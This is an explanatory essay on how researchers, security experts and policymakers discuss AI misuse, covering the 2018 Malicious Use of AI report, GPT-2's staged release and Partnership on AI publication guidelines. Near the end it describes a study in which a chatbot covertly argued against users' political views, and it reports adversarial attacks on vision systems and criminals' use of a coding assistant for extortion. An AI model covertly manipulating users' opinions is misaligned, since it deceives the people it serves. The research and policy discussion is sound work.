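# How AI researchers, security experts and policymakers discuss the misuse of AI, and what independent institutes contribute

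## Misuse, dual use and the communities that discuss them

The misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system for harm that its makers did not intend. Governments, criminals and armed groups have all misused AI that companies and universities developed for civilian purposes. The people who try to prevent this belong to separate professions. AI researchers and engineers build the systems. The security community (experts in arms control, intelligence, defence, cybersecurity and biosecurity) studies those who might misuse them. The policy community (officials, diplomats, legislators and their advisers) makes the rules. Since the mid-2010s, several independent institutes have tried to share knowledge between these groups or to challenge what the groups tell each other. The best known include the AI Now Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the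 Partnership on AI (PAI).

### Misuse, accident and structure

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, define misuse in much the same terms. Boulanin and Palayer work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies conflict and arms control, and Ovink works at the United Nations disarmament office. Their definition depends on the makers' wishes. Oddly, this means that if a company sells a model to an army and approves of what the army does with it, that use is not misuse, however much harm follows. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, define misuse more loosely as the unethical use of AI, with malice as the clearest case. Their definition could also cover the army example, but only once people agree on what is unethical. The makers' wishes are easier to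 look up because companies publish terms of use.

In 2019 most analysts sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accident, where an accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, political scientists who both worked with GovAI, were mainly concerned that both categories focus on the immediate cause of harm, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. They added a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives and pressures around it. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On that reading, the railways helped to bring on the war while running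 as their builders intended, though historians still dispute how much they mattered.

In their modern example, pressure on engineers contributed to what looked like a plain accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained.

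The division matters in practice because each kind of cause calls for different remedies and experts. Preventing misuse involves changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access, and consulting people from fields such as biotechnology that have faced the problem before. Preventing accidents requires more careful engineering. When the structure is at fault, changing any one person's behaviour does little to change the risk, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call in social scientists and historians. Boulanin and colleagues use the same categories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, uses roughly the same ones: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks concern jobs and human autonomy rather than the nuclear crises that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe.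 The categories are probably more useful as questions to ask about a single event than as a way to sort events, since a case of misuse may also result partly from a faulty safeguard and a company's rush to release its product.

### Dual use, narrow and broad

Misuse is possible because so much of AI is dual use, a term with two meanings that people often confuse. Boulanin and colleagues trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which applied it to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. Export control still uses the term in a similar sense. The European Union's rules on dual-use exports cover items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to the summary on EUR-Lex. In debates about technology and society, the term is much wider and covers any technology whose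 main purpose is good, or at least not bad, but which also has a harmful use that its developers did not intend. A voice-cloning tool is dual use in this wider sense, though export controls may not cover it.

Boulanin and colleagues give an example of misuse from each of three domains. The political example comes from Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. An AI-generated recording appeared online in the last days before the vote, during a "silent period" in which parties should not discuss the election in the media. In it, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to commit electoral fraud. The candidate quickly denied that it was real, but the clip spread, and a Russia-friendly candidate won. Researchers still debate whether the clip decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved in making it.

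In August 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reported that criminals had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to plan and carry out parts of a data theft and extortion campaign. They used it to choose which data to steal, set the ransom amounts and write the threatening notes. Without it, they would have needed skilled people to do this work.

Commercial drones are the example from the physical domain. Drones for farming and photography increasingly have AI features that let them navigate alone and track people and objects, and armies and armed groups have been quick to exploit these features. DJI, the leading manufacturer, states that it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but combatants in Ukraine have used them on a massive scale. Drones would be useful to armies even without AI, so this case shows less about AI than the other two. It does show that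 a manufacturer's objection does little to prevent military use once the product is on sale.

People misuse many technologies besides AI. A decade ago, Toyota discovered that its pick-up trucks had become the vehicle of choice of the terrorist organisation ISIS. Boulanin and colleagues accept that misuse is not unique to AI, but argue that AI lowers the skill that some attacks require, lets attackers work at a much larger scale, and may open up new kinds of harm. In one experiment, for example, scientists used generative AI to design new toxic molecules. The extortion case is good evidence for the claim about skill, but it is harder to judge how far that claim holds across all misuse. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The World Internet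 Conference, a China-based body with contributors from many countries, still places misuse and crime among the most pressing current concerns in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), on the grounds that they already do tangible harm.

### What each community knows

AI researchers know what a new model can do before almost anyone else, and they know which safeguards work. They know less about attackers. When OpenAI tested its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 for misuse, it concentrated on malware and misleading political content. The misuse it then encountered in practice included spam for a dubious medical product and role-play of racist fantasies, as Boulanin and colleagues recount.

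Security specialists start from the attacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), from a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, sets out a formula familiar in national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The formula treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm. Because the terms are multiplied, a tool that makes someone with no wish to do harm more capable adds nothing to the risk, while a small gain for a determined, well-funded group may add a good deal. The federation values the formula for showing where one can intervene and does not treat it as a precise model.

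These habits of mind lead to disagreement, most visibly over biological weapons. Boulanin and colleagues speak of "familiarity bias". AI researchers tend to stress what is new in a model, and many worry that chatbots will lower the knowledge barrier to making a pathogen. Biosecurity experts tend to compare the model with what came before. They reply that an attacker also needs intent, practical ability and money, and that past state programmes found biological weapons neither easy nor cheap. The historical record supports the biosecurity experts, but it doesn't show what a novice could do with a current model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Assessing the risk further requires knowledge of both the model and laboratory work.

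Officials know which agency has authority, what a law can compel and what other states will accept, but they often cannot check what developers tell them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The Federation of American Scientists describes the same problem in the United States, where private firms hold the most advanced capabilities while government is largely responsible for crisis response and public accountability. It asks for "translation" between the two, and cites Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear safeguards for AI models as a good example. Without such help, officials are badly placed to deal with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not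 work and waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

### Why the gap persists

Discussing misuse is hard partly because the communities involved lack the vocabulary for it. The Federation of American Scientists found that AI, nuclear, biological and cyber specialists had no shared framework or common language. Boulanin and colleagues add that AI students and small companies often lack the words to connect their work with international security. In *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes civilian practitioners as too often unaware of the risks of misuse and unsure of their own role.

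Secrecy does more damage than problems that better teaching could fix. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require classified knowledge. Some experts a company would want for the test must first get a security clearance, and others who have one may not be free to use what they know. Companies also keep secrets, and their terms of service often deter outsiders from testing released models for dangerous behaviour.

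University researchers advance by publishing, and promotion committees give them no credit for time spent considering how someone might abuse their results. Large universities often have review boards that could help. According to the professors whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted, scholars have to approach these boards themselves, and junior scholars in particular often do not, sometimes even when they are required to.

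Diplomats also tend to discuss civilian and military AI separately. When states negotiated the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted, they largely left out how civilian AI might become a weapon, because military AI was outside the agreement's scope. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but they have limited those talks to AI made for armed forces. Neither set of talks therefore covers a shop-bought drone that a soldier arms. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's study still drew the same line, acknowledging that military uses matter but excluding them. Governments divide the subject in a similar way. Economy ministries usually promote responsible development, while cybersecurity agencies and the interior,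 justice, foreign and defence ministries each handle part of misuse.

The divide has narrowed. Governments and companies gave considerable attention to large-scale misuse at the AI safety summits in the United Kingdom in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and the parties to the chemical and biological weapons conventions have begun to discuss AI with industry.

### Warnings that instruct

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This risk gives even people who want to share what they know a reason to hesitate. The obvious kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such detail, because a capable developer who hears that something is possible may work out the rest. The attention hazard is the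 most awkward for anyone who studies misuse. Attackers must search a vast number of ways to do harm for the effective ones, and a public discussion of society's worst weaknesses narrows that search, even if every fact was already public.

Withholding information also carries risks. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. Defenders also cannot prepare for a threat they were never warned about. Bostrom does not weigh the harms in his typology against the benefits of openness, so researchers can use it to identify risks but not to decide when to publish. A reasonable test is whether attackers or defenders would learn more from publication. A warning is most useful when attackers already know of a weakness and defenders do not.

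Partial disclosure is a common compromise. The scientists who designed toxic molecules with AI published the general logic of their experiment but left out the details. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data but released the idea, and frequent citation of their paper has since drawn attention to it. AI companies also argue for partial disclosure. Their representatives told Boulanin and colleagues that a full account of their tests and safeguards would help attackers get round them, and that they preferred to share such details only with other companies and government agencies. The danger is real, but the argument also suits a company that wants to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders who cannot see the tests have no good way to tell which motive a company has. Independent experts have therefore pressed for more disclosure.

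### What an institute can do

A civil-society AI institute is a non-profit organization outside government and industry that studies AI and tries to inform or change decisions about it. The AI Now Institute, in New York, studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that sell it. GovAI, which began at the University of Oxford, researches how governments and companies should manage the risks of advanced AI. The Partnership on AI (PAI) brings technology companies together with academics and advocacy groups to develop good practices.

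An independent institute can bring together people who would not otherwise meet. Between 2025 and 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, held six roundtables for AI companies, officials, and nuclear, biological, cyber and military specialists. Hosts often apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This eases the problem of secrecy a little, but it also means that readers cannot trace the resulting claims to their sources.

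An independent institute can also work out who might cause a given harm, by what steps, and how much AI would add. The structural perspective is a small example. Two researchers with ties to GovAI proposed it in 2019, and SIPRI and the UN were still using it in 2025. This work requires staff with time to learn a second field, and product teams and busy ministries cannot easily spare that time.

Independent institutes also set norms. They can publish guidance on careful conduct, such as when to withhold a research result, years before any legislature considers the issue. They cannot enforce these norms, which last only as long as companies and senior researchers choose to follow them.

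Finally, an institute can criticise companies. This matters most when a harmful use doesn't count as misuse because the company approves of it. The company's own safety team then has no breach of the rules to report, so the objection has to come from someone the company does not employ. One institute may find it hard to fill all these roles at once, because companies are likely to confide more in an institute that hosts their discussions than in one that criticises them.

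## The 2018 report on the malicious use of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report of about 100 pages with 26 authors, was one of the earliest attempts to get these communities to write together. Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how people might deliberately do harm with AI over the next five years and what could stop them. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and judged harm from the victim's point of view. Unlike the later definition from SIPRI and the UN, theirs does not depend on what an AI system's makers want, so it can cover harmful uses that the makers approve of.

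### From a workshop to a report

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. The first day began with talks on neglected risks in cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and, later, defences. A smaller group met on the second day, agreed that the subject needed a research agenda, and voted on which defences looked useful and achievable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and to outside specialists.

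The attendance list has 36 names, including researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, security scholars, a lawyer from Yale and a weapons expert from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Sixteen attendees became authors. Ten more authors joined later, including two researchers at Endgame, a cybersecurity company, who had shown that a program could learn to disguise malware from antivirus software. No attendee or author listed a government as their employer. The report's first recommendation was addressed to the policy community, which took part only through think tanks and academics.

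Each group had its own reasons to join. Brundage told Reuters that there was "a gap in the literature" on malicious use (Auchard, *Artificial Intelligence Raises Real Risks from Malicious Hackers, Rogue States*). OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, supplied three authors. It wrote in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) that it had spent two years working out its internal policies and now wanted to discuss the issues with a wider audience. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that generally favours openness, was the least obvious partner. In its statement on the release, EFF said it was worried about computer security and argued that computers are too insecure to be a good platform for high-stakes uses of machine learning. The Future of Life Institute, which later funded the Federation of American Scientists' roundtables, paid for part of the work.

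### How AI changes threats

Brundage and colleagues based their forecasts on a few general properties of AI. They call an AI system efficient if, once trained, it can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if adding computing power or making copies lets it do the task many more times. AI systems are often both. AI methods also spread quickly, and in 2018 other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks.

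These properties expand existing threats. The report's main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker poses as a friend or colleague and writes a message tailored to one victim. This takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to choose a valuable target, study the target's contacts and write something plausible. If software does most of that work, more people can attempt the attack, including people who do not speak the victim's language. Experienced attackers can also attempt it more often and target people who were previously not worth the effort.

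AI may also make people more willing to attack, since someone who sends an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim. The report's evidence is that military drone operators, who still watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This suggests that watching is distressing, but it's weak evidence that people who don't have to watch will attack more.

Some threats are new because AI can do things that people cannot. Most people cannot convincingly imitate a stranger's voice, and no team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm. Other new threats come from weaknesses in AI. An attacker can change a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, even though any human driver would recognise it. If many vehicles run the same system, one attack could make all of them fail at once.

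Attackers have usually had to choose between quantity and quality. Crude phishing emails cost almost nothing to send but rarely succeed, while tailored ones work better but take time. AI weakens this trade-off, so Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective and more finely targeted. They also expected attacks to become harder to trace and to exploit flaws in AI systems more often.

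All of this assumed that defenders did not adapt. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that efficient, scalable software also helps defenders, as spam filters show, and did not try to settle which side would gain more in the long run. It was clearer that governments and large companies would get good defences first, leaving individuals, small firms and poorer states more vulnerable. It also said that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

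### Three domains and their weak points

Brundage and colleagues applied this analysis to digital security (attacks on computer systems), physical security (attacks on people and infrastructure) and political security (threats to a society's ability to debate truthfully and govern itself). The domains overlap, since a hacker can make a car crash and a forged video can start a riot. SIPRI and the UN later used almost the same categories in a survey of experts.

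Short fictional scenarios illustrate each domain. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the brand a ministry uses. The robot slips in with the ministry's own robots, collects litter for a while, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The police trace it to a shop in Potsdam where the buyer paid cash.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also described where someone could intervene in each domain. It noted that a few companies made most consumer drones, with DJI holding about 70% of the market, so regulators might be able to set minimum security standards. Online platforms could limit how fast an account spreads messages. Large email providers already protected millions of people with a single filter, though an attacker who broke into such a provider could do correspondingly more damage.

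### Recommendations and openness

Some workshop participants feared a vicious circle in which policymakers who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, while researchers might avoid discussing misuse in case it damaged their field's reputation, cost them funding or brought premature regulation. Two of the report's four recommendations respond to this. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should consider possible misuse when choosing what to work on and alert the right people when they foresee harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also advised the AI field to learn from areas with more experience of dual use, especially computer security, and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion. It cited the Partnership on AI and AI Now as places where technical experts had already contributed a good deal.

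It is hard to object to any of this, partly because Brundage and colleagues did not specify who should do it. They were more specific about openness in research. AI researchers normally published their methods, and often their code, and the report asked whether they should sometimes delay or withhold publication. It suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication, particularly in areas such as digital security. A researcher could release anything from a vague description or an outline of the algorithm to the full code with a trained model and tutorials. Releasing less means an attacker needs more skill to reproduce the result, but it also slows legitimate research.

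Another option was central access, in which people use a model on the provider's computers without receiving the code. The provider can then forbid harmful uses and limit how fast anyone can use the service. Companies now offer many of their strongest models this way, but it gives no control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A further option was to share the riskiest results only with organisations that met certain security and ethical standards.

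Central access gives the provider more power, and some workshop participants thought that concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges this view but covers only direct malicious use, so it also leaves out mass unemployment and races between rival developers. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the report, addressed some of what it left out a year later, when he and Zwetsloot proposed their structural perspective.

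*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recalls the difficulties of controlling cryptography through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between states on export controls. It warns that this usual way of regulating dual-use (military and commercial) technology might be one to avoid for AI. The press made the proposals sound stricter than they were, with Auchard writing that the report recommended regulating AI as a dual-use technology.

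### The forecasts against the record

The five-year period ended in early 2023. Few of the forecasts included a date or a probability, so one can judge only whether events broadly resembled them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made predictions about digital attacks that closely resemble later events. In 2018 the report cited no publicly documented attack that used AI, only demonstrations by researchers. It listed as a likely development software that would talk to ransomware victims and estimate how much each could pay. The Claude Code extortion campaign of 2025 involved much the same tasks, though it came two years after the forecast period ended.

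Brundage and colleagues were right to focus on drones in their forecasts of physical attacks, but less accurate about who would use them most. ISIS and Hamas had already used drones by 2018, and Brundage and colleagues expected attacks to outpace defences because drones were cheap and widely available, while radar, nets and interceptors were expensive. They suspected that some of the most worrying attacks would come from small groups and individuals. However, Boulanin and colleagues describe the massive use of DJI drones in Ukraine, in a war between states. DJI's large market share, which Brundage and colleagues had seen as a possible point of control, did not prevent this.

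In politics, the report predicted fabricated recordings of politicians, and the fake audio in Slovakia's 2023 election fits that forecast well. It also predicted personalised propaganda that would reach the most susceptible people with the right message at the right time. Peter Eckersley, a co-author and EFF's chief computer scientist, told E-Commerce Times that algorithms would be "really good at manipulating people". Two studies from 2026 make it possible to test this.

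Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Many of the debaters then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not significantly improve. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

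The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the trained debaters, who were among the best in the world. This mechanism differs from the careful targeting that Brundage and colleagues emphasised, but the result supports their broader point about scale, because an operator can run many copies of an AI that matches top debaters.

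Persuading people is harder when they have no particular reason to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in everyday life. After everyone had a month to get used to it, one group's chatbot began to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

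Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would have been equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that too few conversations touched on the topic, even though the researchers had picked one that comes up easily in talk about jobs and money and on which few Americans hold firm views. They responded by adding economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

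"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was therefore right about how persuasive AI would become, but said less about how hard it would be to get people to talk to an AI. That difficulty may not protect voters from every kind of campaign. Velez and colleagues tested a scenario in which a company quietly steers its own assistant. The 2018 report was more concerned with governments and political groups that approach people directly through fake accounts and targeted messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI for two-way text conversations. Neither experiment shows how many strangers would reply or keep talking.

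### Speculation and secrecy

Some readers in 2018 thought the report too speculative. *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), an unsigned blog post, criticised the report for calling many things "plausible" without estimating how likely or how damaging they were. Without such estimates, it argued, nobody can decide what to deal with first. Vice pointed out that AI still struggled to tell a turtle from a gun. The computer scientist Alan Smeaton praised the report, but told Silicon Republic, in *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018), that nobody can anticipate the later uses of a technology, which leaves only science fiction like *Black Mirror*.

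The publicity for the report probably didn't help. The University of Cambridge's press office wrote in *Global AI experts sound the alarm* of a "clear and present danger" and of commercial drones turned into "face-targeting missiles". Brundage was more modest when he told Auchard that the group had ended up with "a lot more questions than answers".

Brundage and colleagues partly answered these criticisms in the report itself. They presented the scenarios as illustrations, warned that some might never happen, and argued that disagreement among experts was no reason to delay precautions. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Cussins (2018) defended the scenarios as a way to find remedies. The cleaning-robot story, for instance, suggests that governments might register robots. Brundage and colleagues had also counted mistakes like the one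 with the turtle among the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. Smeaton's objection looks weaker in hindsight because some of the scenarios closely resemble later crimes. The blog's complaint still holds, because an official with a limited budget could learn from the report that robot bombs and cloned voices were both possible, but not which to prepare for first.

The other worry was that talk of misuse would encourage secrecy. The report had already said that companies should not use misuse as an excuse when their real motive was to stay ahead of competitors, and that anyone who withheld research should explain why in public so that others could judge the reasons. The report's preferred model, computer security, is also fairly open. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes how researchers in that field tend to publish the flaws they find after warning the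 companies that can fix them, whereas biosecurity and nuclear security are more secretive. The comparison with computer security works best where a fix exists. A company can repair a faulty program in days, but it has no similar fix for people's susceptibility to a persuasive chatbot.

In 2019 OpenAI and EFF disagreed over the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model but at first withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. EFF objected that this "unilateral decision" endangered the norm of open publication, and urged OpenAI to release the full model to academics. EFF's proposal was a form of the selective sharing that the two organisations had put forward together a year earlier.

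## The Partnership on AI and the publication of risky research

OpenAI and EFF both belonged to the Partnership on AI (PAI) when they disagreed over GPT-2. PAI cannot make its members follow good practice, but it can bring them together to debate and then write guidelines. In this case the process took two years and produced six recommendations on how to publish AI research that someone might misuse.

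### Who belongs and who writes

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM announced PAI in September 2016. According to the encyclopedia entry *Partnership on AI*, PAI's first co-chairs worked at Microsoft and DeepMind, and an Apple executive joined the board a few months later. VentureBeat (2020) reported that non-profit groups made up over half of PAI's more than 100 members in October 2020. By 2024, PAI had 126 partners in 16 countries.

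The *Annual Report 2025* of the Partnership on AI (PAI) lists partners including Google, Meta, OpenAI, the BBC, UNICEF, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, which often criticises companies like Google and Meta. The few partners from the security community include the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Companies and foundations fund PAI through donations, and its board chair is a research director at Apple.

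The publication guidelines show how PAI works. A working group of people from member organisations took up the problem. PAI's staff held workshops, studied how other fields handle dangerous findings and wrote the text. Nine people from outside PAI contributed significantly and another 20 gave feedback, including employees of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the 20 was Miles Brundage, who had moved to OpenAI since the 2018 report. PAI noted that the guidelines did not represent the views of any member. Such a note makes it easier for a company's staff to take part, but it also lets the company ignore a recommendation it helped to write.

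### The staged release of GPT-2

*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a program that had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening in fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. It therefore released only a much smaller model and a technical paper, withholding the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and mainly hoped to gain time for a discussion.

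The experiment became a staged release, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and watches how people use each one before publishing the next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI released versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers who wanted to study the risks.

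A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recalled that many machine learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision as a bid for publicity that also made its results harder to check. People in AI policy, the researcher said, mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially dangerous. Lawfare reported that some critics suggested the company rename itself "ClosedAI".

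People also disagreed about how good fake text must be to do harm. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake news had never needed to be consistent or convincing, so a program with GPT-2's faults could still produce harmful fake news. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release and pointed out that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident of the danger.

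By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size model. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers. Two other developers, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, adopted similar staged releases. OpenAI thus persuaded some of the people who could have made its caution pointless, but it remarked that it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation about unreleased work, and that such talks meant being candid about proprietary systems.

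Outside researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version. Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this rate too low for the detector to be used without human judgment and other evidence.

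When it released the full model, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". That could mean that the model was never dangerous, or that attackers had used it without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

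A year later, OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through an online interface without releasing the model itself. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) counts this as the company's second break with the norms of the field. This break is harder to judge than the first, because restricting access kept the model away from spammers but also gave OpenAI a product.

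### From a dinner to a set of guidelines

In March 2019 PAI and OpenAI held a dinner at which the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company. The panel had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical breakthrough, complete with code, data and a trained model. One such breakthrough generated realistic video, and another automatically found flaws in software. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley wrote up the results for PAI in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* Eckersley had also worked on the 2018 report.

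The guests doubted that a review could keep a result secret for good, because other laboratories would probably reach it within months or years and news might leak sooner. They thought it more realistic to consider delaying a result and what defences people could build in that time. Many also thought it easier to change a project at the design stage than to finish it and then decide not to publish. In a short survey of 20 AI researchers afterwards, one group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and a third wanted to share risky work only within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, its members should follow common rules.

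PAI began a joint project with OpenAI in June 2019 and looked for lessons in older fields. Computer security was an obvious model, because researchers there customarily warn software makers before publishing a flaw. PAI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* notes, however, that AI researchers often have nobody to warn. Realistic fake video, for example, exploits human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to fix the weakness. A researcher could alert people who work on detecting fakes, but somebody would have to check that they really do, since anyone can claim to.

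PAI also set out ways researchers can hold work back. Besides releasing it in stages, they can wait until defences are ready, announce a fixed date that gives others time to prepare, or hold off until a rival is about to publish something similar. These measures reduce the number of people able to misuse the work and may delay misuse, but none stops a determined attacker permanently.

Each option can also fail if only one organisation adopts it. PAI imagined a company that delays its system to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar one without any. In another example, a team withholds its training data and a conference rejects the paper because the rules require authors to publish their data. PAI also shared a concern raised in the 2018 report, that a company might claim to be acting responsibly when it is protecting commercial secrets. These examples are the best argument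 for a body like PAI, since no single laboratory can solve such problems by being careful.

### The six recommendations

The Partnership on AI (PAI) published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021. PAI mostly asked AI researchers to publish more, whereas Brundage and colleagues had asked in 2018 whether they should sometimes publish less. PAI considered wide publication the responsible course for most research and thought withholding should be rare. It made six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The recommendations deal with "downstream consequences", which include accidents and unintended effects as well as misuse.

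PAI asks individual researchers to explain in their papers what is new in the work and why they did it, discuss its possible consequences, and report how much computing power they used. The computing figure helps security specialists estimate what an attacker would need to build something similar. PAI also wants researchers to discuss consequences routinely, for example by holding seminars or asking colleagues in other disciplines what they foresee.

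PAI asks research leaders, such as laboratory heads and managers, to review possible consequences early, when a team is still forming its ideas and can easily change course. The review can be a formal approval process or a regular conversation. PAI also asks leaders to commend researchers who point out risks. These researchers have reason to keep quiet because they may lose funding, have a paper rejected or see a rival publish first while a review drags on.

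PAI recommends that conferences and journals make the discussion of consequences part of peer review. Reviewers would judge only whether authors have thought seriously about the consequences, much as they would judge a literature review. A separate panel with experts from several fields would decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. This panel should look for ways to publish at least part of the work, perhaps by removing some details or giving the code only to vetted people. PAI had good reason to separate the two reviews, because authors would learn to say less about risks if the same panel both graded their honesty and rejected papers for being risky.

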